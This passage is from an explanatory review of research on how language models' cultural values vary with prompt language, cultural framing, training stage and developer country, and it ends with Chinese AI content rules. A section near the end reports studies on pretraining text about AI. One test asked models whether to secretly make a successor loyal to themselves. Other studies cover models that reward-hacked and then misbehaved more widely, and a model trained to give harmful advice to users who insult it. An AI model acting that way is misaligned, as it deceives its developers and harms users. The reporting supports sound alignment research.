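Most of the tests described so far used English, but many people write to assistants in other languages. A student in Cairo can ask about marriage in Arabic, or ask in English and mention being Egyptian. Researchers distinguish between changing the prompt language, which is the language of the question, and cultural framing, which tells the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country. Prompt language is the vaguer hint, since people in some twenty countries speak Arabic. Both change models' answers, but cultural framing more often moves them towards the answers that people in the named country give.

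### GPT and ERNIE in Chinese and English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave tests from cultural psychology to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. Some tests measure social orientation, or whether people see themselves mainly as separate individuals (independent) or as members of groups (interdependent). Others measure cognitive style. A person with an analytic style tends to explain a driver's rudeness by the driver's character, while a person with a holistic style looks to the situation, such as a traffic jam. Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese, and more independent and analytic ones in English. MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, describes the first pattern as common in China and the second in the United States.

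Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that the original study used only two models and between 4 and 12 items per task. They ran four similar tasks, with 30 to 60 items each, on eight newer models and found no overall effect of language on any task. Seven of the 32 combinations of model and task did show a statistically significant difference between languages, where chance alone would produce one or two. No model showed such a difference on more than two of the four tasks.

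Sun and Wang could not repeat the study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. They wrote their own items and also made the models give reasons for each answer. In one task, they told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person, which leaves less room for language to change the answers. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original paper, declined the critique on the grounds that it did not challenge the conclusions enough. Together, the two papers support the modest claim that language can shift answers of this kind, but that the shift depends on the model and the task.

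### Ten models in eleven languages

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) compared the two interventions directly. It used 39 questions from the WVS and the 24 questions of Hofstede's questionnaire, and paired each of eleven languages with one country, such as Hindi with India and Dutch with the Netherlands. Native speakers checked the translations. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, answered every question twelve times in each of four versions. This produced 332,640 responses between November 2024 and April 2025.

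One version of the prompt asked the question in the local language and added nothing. It was unusable because the models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time very important and sometimes not important at all, with the explanation that an artificial intelligence doesn't need any. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté therefore compared only the other three versions. The language-only version told the model to answer "from the perspective of a human". The other two named a nationality, one in the local language and one in English.

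Changing the language shifted the model's answers about as much as naming a nationality did. To see whether they shifted in the right direction, the study correlated people's average answers to each question across the eleven countries with the model's. A correlation of 1 means the model's answers rise and fall from country to country exactly as people's do, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Version of the question | WVS (23 questions) | Hofstede (6 dimensions) |
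|---|---|---|
| Local language, no nationality | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, nationality named | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The WVS column leaves out questions on which countries or models hardly differ. With only eleven countries, the correlation for any single question is unreliable, but the order of the three versions was the same for all ten models on both surveys. Naming the nationality and asking in the local language gave a worse match than naming it and asking in English. Much of the variation that language adds is apparently unrelated to how people in those countries differ.

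The models matched human differences best on casual sex, sex before marriage and the importance of religion. On the importance of politics and of knowing about science, their answers often varied in the opposite direction to people's.

A second calculation compared each model's whole set of answers with each country's. In every version, the models were closest to people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever the developer was based. When the models were asked in Arabic, their answers correlated at 0.69 with those of Germans and Americans, and at 0.26 with those of Egyptians. Naming the culture in English raised the correlation with Egyptians to 0.48, but this did not help everywhere. When the models answered in English as Indians, their answers correlated at 0.67 with those of Germans and 0.20 with those of Indians.

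The four favoured countries also resemble one another, so a model close to one of them will be fairly close to the rest. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe the models' own profile as neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, especially social tolerance. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, the models gave tolerant answers in nearly every language. The spread between countries on this question (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.59 for people, compared with 0.10 for models when only the language changed and 0.29 when the prompt named a nationality in English.

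### Trolley problems in 107 languages

A set of eleven languages leaves out most languages with little text online. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) covered 107 languages, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The researchers varied the groups' age, sex, fitness, social status, species and size, and wrote 460 dilemmas per language with the options in both orders. Models tend to avoid such choices, so the prompt included the start of the answer, ending with "it should save". The researchers compared the choices of 19 models with about 40 million human judgements from the Moral Machine experiment.

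Most models matched people's preferences poorly, and the match varied considerably between languages. It was not systematically worse in languages with little training text, which is evidence against the simple idea that more text in a language brings a model closer to its speakers. This is only mildly encouraging for speakers of small languages, since most models did poorly overall. The models were mostly small or old, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o-mini. Google Translate produced the prompts, so some of the differences between languages may come from translation errors.

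### Fluent Danish without Danish values

Newer models write much better Danish than older ones. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether a model's opinions also move closer to those of a language's speakers as it gets better at the language, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the percentage in favour with real survey results. The prompt named no country, so the language was the only clue to whose opinions the model should imagine.

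They then compared these scores with each model's results on language benchmarks. Among Google's Gemma models, which ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, better performance in a language was associated with a closer match to its speakers' values. Three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, did not show this pattern. Outside English, the relationship was either negative or too weak to distinguish from zero.

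A model can be skilled in a language without reflecting its speakers' values, because it learns the two from different evidence. It can write correct Danish and understand it well without knowing how many Danes accept abortion. Rystrøm and colleagues also point out that post-training relies mostly on English, so a company can improve its model for Danish users without training it on any Danish opinions.

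A model's consistency predicted how closely its answers matched those of real respondents better than its language skill did. When the researchers repeated the same topics, the models' simulated surveys agreed with one another less than repeated samples of real respondents did. The correlations between those real samples ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. Part of the link between consistency and matching is mathematical, because answers that change at random can't correlate strongly with anything. A new model may therefore seem to have moved toward Danish values when its answers have only become more consistent.

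### Moral differences between countries

A model could get every country's exact opinions wrong and still preserve the differences between countries. If Egyptians are stricter than Swedes about divorce, for example, its answers might still be stricter in Arabic than in Swedish. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini preserves such differences. They asked it 13 questions about whether acts such as tax cheating, abortion and political violence are justifiable, in the languages interviewers had used in each country. If a country's survey used several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the interviews.

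The model's answers varied from language to language, but the variation did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. The gap between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Most of the narrowing came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, on which the model's answers in all languages fell within the range typical of WEIRD countries. Its answers condemned bribery and fare-dodging almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do. On political violence, however, which people in nearly all countries reject, the model's answers differed more between countries than people's answers did.

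The study's design causes some of the compression. Kenya's interviewers used English for 86% of their interviews, so the model's "Kenyan" answers are mostly the same answers that represent Britain. Mexico and Spain also share most of their answers. Shared languages can't explain the result for countries with a language of their own, such as Japan or Thailand. They do limit what language can do for users, because a Kenyan who writes in English gives the model no more sign of being Kenyan than of being British. The study used one small model of the GPT-4 generation, so newer models may behave differently.

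### A neutral point that moves

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts instead of survey answers. They had 11 models write about 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral.

Other programs then turned each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a simple classifier learned to separate the passages for the position from those against. It gave each neutral passage a score between −1 (against) and +1 (for):

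score = 2σ(*x* · *β*) − 1

Here *x* is the passage's list of numbers, *β* is the list of weights the classifier learned, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers put the scores on a common scale, then averaged them to find the neutral point, which is where the model's supposedly neutral writing falls between the two sides.

Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and choice of model for 12%. But only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The other 88% was between passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, mainly because the requests were worded differently. Language therefore explains about 7% of the variation between individual passages, and rephrasing a question may change the answer more than translating it does.

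No language was consistently more or less favourable across all topics. Arabic passages were the most favourable to democracy and Japanese passages the least, but the two languages were almost equally favourable to public transport. The pattern was similar across models, with a mean correlation of 0.61 between each model's results and the average of the other ten.

Amayuelas and colleagues then tested whether the pattern matches human values. For the 11 topics with suitable WVS questions, they combined country averages into one figure per language, weighted by number of native speakers, and compared the 16 figures with the 16 neutral points. They found no significant correlation for any topic after correcting for running 11 tests.

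This is a weak test because each language supplies only one data point, however many passages the models write. With 16 points, sizeable correlations often arise by chance, so a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant in a single test. The correction raises that threshold to about 0.67 for a topic that stands out alone. At that threshold, the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5, which is large for social science, only about one time in five. Combining countries also makes the human data less precise, since Bolivians and Spaniards share one figure.

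The two quantities also differ in kind, because a WVS average is a position on a fixed scale, while the neutral point is relative to the arguments the same model wrote in the same language. If a model's arguments for and against both became more conservative in Thai, its neutral point might not move. The study rules out a very strong and general link with survey values, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

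### Why answers differ between languages

One likely reason a model's answers change with the language is that its training texts differ. People who write about marriage in Arabic and in Danish say different things, and pretraining teaches a model to continue text in each language as its writers would. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy et al., 2024) found that how closely a model's answers matched those of survey respondents in Egypt and the United States depended on both the language of its pretraining text and the language of the prompt. More specifically, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that a study in *Nature* traced some political answers about China to state-controlled media in the training data.

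Translation can also create differences unrelated to the model's values. The English WVS asks about "having casual sex". Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the official German version describes intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model that gives a stricter answer in Arabic may be answering a different question.

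Amayuelas and colleagues estimated the effect of wording by swapping near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding", within a language. This moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. To explain the whole language effect, wording would need to have a considerably larger effect than the swaps had. Still, all eleven models received the same translated phrases, so the pattern they share may partly come from the translation. Testing the models with another, independent set of translations would help settle this.

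The third cause instead makes answers more alike. A multilingual model uses one set of internal numbers for all its languages, so what it learns in one can affect its answers in another. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite research in which English seemed to function as GPT-3.5's native language, and other work suggesting that models store even their knowledge of foreign cultures in English. If so, a question in Hindi may draw on much the same opinions as a question in English. This would explain why the ten models stayed close to the same four countries in every language, and why naming a nationality worked best in English. But Rigouts Terryn and Bulté examined only the answers, so their study can't confirm what happens inside the models.

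### How far does naming a country help?

Tao and colleagues proposed a remedy that any user can apply, which they called cultural prompting. They told OpenAI's models to answer as an average human being "born in" and "living in" a given country, then measured again how far the models' answers were from that country's on the cultural map. For GPT-4o, the average distance from the 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about as large as the distance between the model's usual answers and Uruguay's. GPT-3 improved much less, from 2.39 to 2.11.

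The average conceals very different results:

| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Cultural prompting reduced the distance for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's usual answers were already so close to those of Finns that there was almost no room to improve, but they became much less similar when the model was told to answer as a Finn. The instruction therefore helps most where the model's usual answers are far from a country's, and can do harm where they are already close.

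All of these prompts were in English. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on models from outside OpenAI and again found that naming a country shifted the answers. It also used a program to search for better instructions, which beat the hand-written ones in most cases.

Wedgwood and colleagues showed in July 2026 that the form of the instruction also affects a model's answers. They put their 101 WVS questions to four newer models for 13 pairs of language and country, including Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. They asked in the local language without naming a country, and they also tried three kinds of framing. The user could say "I am from Jordan", tell the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, or ask how someone from Jordan would answer. The table shows how much closer the answers to each version were to those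 of the matching population than the answers to a plain English question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User names own country | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
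| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

When only the language of the question changed, three of the four models gave answers slightly less like those of the new language's speakers. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that using a country's own language usually raised its score, but they set a different task, in which models were given worked examples and wrote out percentages.

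Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three framings scored about the same. Even so, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.261 while its average gap from the population fell only from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth, so most of the movement brought it no closer to the population. Gemini's result is incomplete because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions.

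The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's predictions for the last three were worse than its plain answers in English. All four models improved most on religion. They did much worse on trust in institutions and on democracy, where GPT-5.4 overestimated Indians' trust and missed Chinese respondents' unusually high trust. The models seem to predict the best-known differences between societies, such as how religious they are, better than the less obvious ones.

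A model that relies on well-known contrasts can easily produce caricatures. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini about an ideal job from a Dutch perspective, it described organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". Such replies may still score well if the number at the end is close to the national average.

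People who ask for advice seldom want a prediction of what their compatriots would say, so the framing that worked best is also the furthest from ordinary use. They are more likely to mention where they live, which brought the answers closer by at most 0.038 in this test.

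## At which stage of training do cultural values enter a model?

Naming a country moves a model's answers only part of the way from their default. That default could come from the pretraining text, from the example answers and ratings used in post-training, or from the principles a developer writes down. The evidence so far suggests that models learn most of what they know about different societies in pretraining, and that training on example answers most influences which societies they favour by default.

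### The mix of text in pretraining

Some languages are far better represented in web text than others. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists each language's share of a 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English makes up 44.8%. German, with 134 million speakers, makes up 6.0%, while Hindi, with 609 million, makes up 0.19%. German therefore has about 140 times as much text per speaker as Hindi.

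*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* found that the mix of languages in pretraining data has some effect on a model's values. But more text in a language does not guarantee a better match with its speakers' values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that attempts to pretrain models for Sweden and Japan had limited results.

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured how much training material has any cultural content. They had a language model label 5.6 million items from public datasets, looking for things like customs, holidays, food, social preferences and stereotypes.

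| Dataset | Used for | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference ratings | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Example answers, written by a multilingual community | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference ratings, from a multilingual community | 50% |

Much of the drop after pretraining comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics accounts for 42% of the items in Dolci Instruct and 89% of those in OpenThoughts. But the share also falls within subjects, from 88% to 49% in the humanities and arts. The last two rows show that post-training data can contain a lot of cultural content if people from many countries write it.

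The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall drop. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' prompts from the later datasets. They also took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, so small languages count for more in their sample than in ordinary training. Human labellers also often disagreed about what counts as cultural. And a shortage of cultural content doesn't make a model Western, since material such as algebra problems contains no views on questions like divorce. Sahu and colleagues worry that long training on such material may weaken what a model learned earlier, but their counts can't show whether it does.

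### Why compare a model before and after post-training?

A base model has finished pretraining but has had no post-training. Some developers release it alongside the finished assistant. Both versions have the same design and learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference in what they learned must come from post-training. Researchers can conclude this without knowing what was in the pretraining text, which most companies keep secret. If the developer also releases a version from partway through post-training, researchers can narrow down which stage of post-training caused the difference.

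The comparison is imperfect because a base model continues text and may not answer a question. Researchers have to show it a few questions with answers first, and these examples can influence its reply. They also can't tell from the comparison whether post-training created a preference or strengthened an existing one.

### The models that keep choosing Japan

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used this comparison to study which countries models default to. They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages. They left the place open in each question and instructed the model to choose one. They gave all 31,680 versions to eight chat models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Another model extracted the countries from each answer, with 98% accuracy in a manual check of 264 answers.

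The models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. They did so in anywhere from 43% of answers, for Command R from the Canadian company Cohere, to 78%, for GPT-4o-mini. Among other countries, they named Japan most often, with about 13,300 mentions, followed by the United States with 9,500 and India with 3,900. Japan led for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini. Even in English, the models named Japan more often than the United States.

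Models also named a wider range of countries in languages with more web text. They named 157 countries on average in English, but only 41 in Assamese, where 83% of answers were about India. The rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of countries named was 0.84, which suggests that pretraining does affect the range of examples.

To find out where the preference for Japan comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of eight older open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, asking the questions only in English. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, from an average of 148 in the base versions to 341 in the finished ones. The finished versions named more countries overall, 149 instead of 116, but spread their answers less evenly. Average mentions of India, France, Mexico and Russia fell.

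Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe this as a narrowing towards Japan and the United States, but their figures support this much better for Japan. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four, including all three Qwen models. Base models also left far more questions without a usable answer (243 on average, compared with 13 after post-training). Per 100 usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

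The OLMo models, from the American research institute Ai2, allowed a finer comparison because Ai2 also releases the version trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The table shows how often each version named the two countries in its answers to the 1,320 questions.

| Model | Japan: base | Japan: after example answers | Japan: finished | US: base | US: after example answers | US: finished |
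|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |

Most of the change happened when the models learned from example answers, and later training did little to reverse it. The country that gained most differed between models. Prompt format doesn't seem to explain the result, because finished OLMo models still favoured the two countries when given the same prompt as the base versions. The study doesn't identify which example answers were responsible.

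All of this concerns the examples a model uses, which aren't the same as its values. A model that picks Japan as an example when asked about family life may still give advice about a family quarrel that would be very unusual in Japan.

### Example answers, ratings and raters

*Value Drifts* (2025) directly tracked the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. It found that training on example answers generally sets a model's values and that later training on preferences rarely changes them. This agrees with the OLMo results, although the two studies measured different things. But preference training can still matter. When the researchers built a preference dataset whose values they controlled, different training methods produced different values from the same data.

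Political tests support the same conclusion. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites work by David Rozado in which finished assistants leaned left while base models were close to neutral. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a base model that answered at random would also score near the middle.

The people who rate answers may be one source of cultural values, since many work in Western countries and may reward the views they are used to. Direct evidence is scarce. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, kept answering 7 or 8 out of 10 when asked how important God is to various Chinese people, although 52% of Chinese respondents answer 1. They suspect that raters preferred a moderately religious answer because it seemed safer, but they didn't check this by examining the ratings or testing the base model. Some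 datasets, such as UltraFeedback, use ratings written by AI models instead of people, and these models may pass on the leanings of whoever trained them.

### The principles developers write down

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both cover how a model should act when its users disagree about values. The January 2026 version of the constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on both sides of deep moral and political divides. Under this document, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions and keep its own opinion on subjects such as abortion to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if this is unwelcome. It should also act in ways that people from many traditions could accept, and be wary of making the world less diverse.

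The 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell models to take an objective point of view by default. On most moral questions, a model should explain the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking sides. But it should clearly state that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

The two documents therefore prescribe similar behaviour, but the constitution puts more weight on character and on fair terms between people who disagree, while the Model Spec relies more on neutral presentation and a fixed exception. Both need a line between open and settled questions, and societies draw it in different places. A balanced answer about homosexuality may seem hostile to a reader in Stockholm and permissive to one in Amman.

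None of the studies above isolates the effect of such documents on a model's cultural values, so the size of that effect is hard to judge. Written principles can change behaviour. In an experiment cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, principles gathered from the public reduced social bias. Governments can also impose their own principles, as China does with its rules on model content.

### How models represent countries internally

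Researchers can also look for cultural values in a model's internal numbers instead of its answers. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Culture Within* with three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. They used descriptions of customs in 75 countries to write 9,261 everyday scenarios, such as whether a host should open a gift in front of the guest.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Arif and colleagues recorded the state just before the model began its answer. They averaged it over all the scenarios for a country, then subtracted the average for all 75 countries, which left a list *v* of what is distinctive about that country. The distance between countries *j* and *k* is:

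distance = 1 − cos(*v*ⱼ, *v*ₖ)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers calculated a similar distance from people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers 43 of the countries, and compared the two sets of distances across all 903 pairs of those countries.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation at the layer chosen in advance | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
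| Same layer, after removing the effect of geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Correlation at the best layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Countries whose people hold similar values therefore tend to have similar representations inside the models, and not only because they are neighbours. The three models also arranged the countries in much the same way, although different developers built them. Arif and colleagues think the most likely reason is that all three learned from similar descriptions of those countries. This would suggest that the shared arrangement comes from pretraining, but they didn't compare the models before and after post-training.

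These correlations don't show that a model shares anyone's values. An atheist who has read widely about religion could sort countries by how religious they are. The correlations also don't show that the model represents each country's values correctly, because they compare only distances. If a model reversed a scale, so that Sweden and Egypt swapped ends and every other country moved to match, the distances would stay the same. The correlations are also modest. Squaring them gives 0.08 to 0.29, so the ranking of distances in the survey accounts for less than a third of the variation in the models' ranking. The figures for the best layers are inflated as well, because the researchers could pick those layers only after seeing the results.

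The study's other experiments show more about behaviour. In all three models, naming the United States changed the hidden state less than naming any other country. So a model that hasn't been told the country starts close to where it would be if the user had named the United States. When no country was named, the models' free answers fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points better than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

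A false statement in the prompt can also override what a model has learned about a custom without erasing it. Llama correctly answered that it is polite to decline a second helping in Sweden, but when the prompt included a false statement to the contrary, it presented the false custom as Swedish. When Arif and colleagues blocked the effect of the false statement inside Llama and Gemma, the models again gave the right answer in more than 85% of the cases they had originally got right.

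### Can fine-tuning correct a mismatch?

If example answers strongly influence a model's defaults, training on more of them might correct a poor match. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this in September 2026 with Qwen3-4B and Bielik-11B, a Polish model. They described 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times how important God would be to each type. They measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance.

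They then picked the five types each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. For each type, they trained the model on the most common answers that real people of that type gave to other survey questions, leaving out everything about religion. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. Training took less than 15 minutes on one chip.

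Bielik's mismatch with all five of its American types fell, by an average of 16.8%. Qwen's mismatch grew for four of the five Chinese types and barely changed for the fifth. Qwen is the smaller model and started with a larger mismatch, so we can't tell from the experiment why the method failed there.

The training that improved Bielik's match with Americans worsened its match with Chinese types, where the mismatch grew by about 50% on average. Its match with Slovak types improved by 10%. Before the training, the five worst-matched types were all American; afterwards, they were all older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the training made Bielik's answers more religious for every type, which improved the match for Americans and Slovaks but not for the mostly secular Chinese. They still credit Bielik with learning cultural patterns that carry over from one question to another.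 But a general shift up the scale would produce the same gain for Americans, and a test with a single question can't separate the two explanations.

The content of the training examples may matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which English examples that reflected Japanese moral norms worked better than Japanese examples that reflected Western ones.

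Arif and colleagues had more success with a narrower aim. They trained their three models to correct false statements about a country's customs, and the share of good answers to such prompts rose from 16–47% to 85–93%. The models also improved on eight countries left out of the training. Unlike Bielik, they were learning how to treat a claim in the prompt, which doesn't favour one country over another. But they also became more likely to question true statements, and their answers to prompts that described a custom correctly got 5 to 7 points worse.

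### Do stories about AI change how models behave?

Pretraining text contains novels, news and arguments about AI, so a society's stories about intelligent machines might influence the machines it builds. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested part of this idea by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one version and badly for the other. These documents included science fiction, film plots, news articles and research papers.

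The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in scenarios such as designing its own successor. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action, one its developers would not want, such as secretly making the successor loyal to itself.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
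| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Documents about badly behaved AI had less consistent effects. After post-training, the model trained with them throughout pretraining did better than the ordinary one, but adding them only near the end of pretraining could cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

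These were small models choosing between two options, and each added document closely resembled one of the test scenarios. The last column of the table partly answers that objection. Other work suggests that such documents can change later behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the models were trained on documents that broke the link between such cheating and being bad.

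Stories without AI in them can affect an assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Assistants took on more traits from characters who resembled them, such as helpful people, than from characters who didn't, such as dismissive people. They also adopted more habits and moral beliefs from characters linked to universities such as Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters linked to less prestigious universities.

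That last result suggests that a character's social background can affect how much a model learns from that character, so nationality is an obvious thing to test. Neither study tested it. Tice and colleagues trained their models in English, and *Story Imprinting* compares characters by manner and education. No experiment seems to have varied the language or culture of the stories while keeping everything else the same, so nobody knows whether a model trained on Japanese robot stories would behave differently from one trained on American ones.

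## Do models built in different countries express different values?

A developer's home country could affect its models in two ways. The developer's staff and training text may carry local views on family, religion or work, and the government may have rules about models' answers on politics. Tests have found clear differences between many Chinese and Western models on politics, especially on questions about China. The evidence for national differences on everyday moral questions is much weaker.

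### Autonomy and harmony

*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, compared Western and Chinese models. The Western models consistently prioritised individualistic values such as autonomy, while the Chinese models favoured values concerned with relationships, such as harmony. If this finding is right, a student who wants to drop a degree her parents chose would hear more about her family from a Chinese assistant and more about her own wishes from an American one. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference to both pretraining and human feedback.

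The survey tests show little sign that models built in different countries express different values. The ten models tested in eleven languages were closest to the same four countries, including the Netherlands, wherever their developers were based. DeepSeek-R1 was a closer match to Americans than to Chinese people.

Both results can be right, because one compares models with each other and the other compares models with people. In an invented example, people and models rate who should choose a grown child's career, from 1 (the child alone) to 10 (the parents alone). The Dutch average is 2 and the Chinese average is 7, while an American model answers 2 and a Chinese model answers 3.5. The Chinese model gives the family more weight than the American one does, but its answer is still much closer to the Dutch average than to the Chinese one.

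A fair comparison also has to use the same language for every model, because both GPT and ERNIE gave more group-minded answers in Chinese. A researcher who questioned Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English could easily mistake an effect of language for an effect of where the models were built.

Gloo, a Colorado company, ranked leading models by how well their answers fit a Christian worldview. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 both made the top six, ahead of several American models, according to The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* (2025). The ranking reflects one company's idea of a Christian answer. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's everyday values follow its developer's nationality, since the developers in Hangzhou presumably did not design their models to fit an American Christian worldview.

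*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found political slant in the model's answers on culture and lifestyle as well as on openly political topics. A question about food or travel, for example, can become political if it touches on Taiwan or Tibet.

### What China requires of a model

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Hardly anyone would object to the words themselves, so the prohibitions matter more. The measures ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with obscenity, ethnic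 hatred and false information. Because harmony is an official value, a Chinese model could learn a preference for it from government texts as well as from what people write about their families.

The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use models without offering them to the public there. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

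A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), applies these principles in a list of 31 risks, divided into five groups. The first group contains eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu were among the many organisations that helped draft the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

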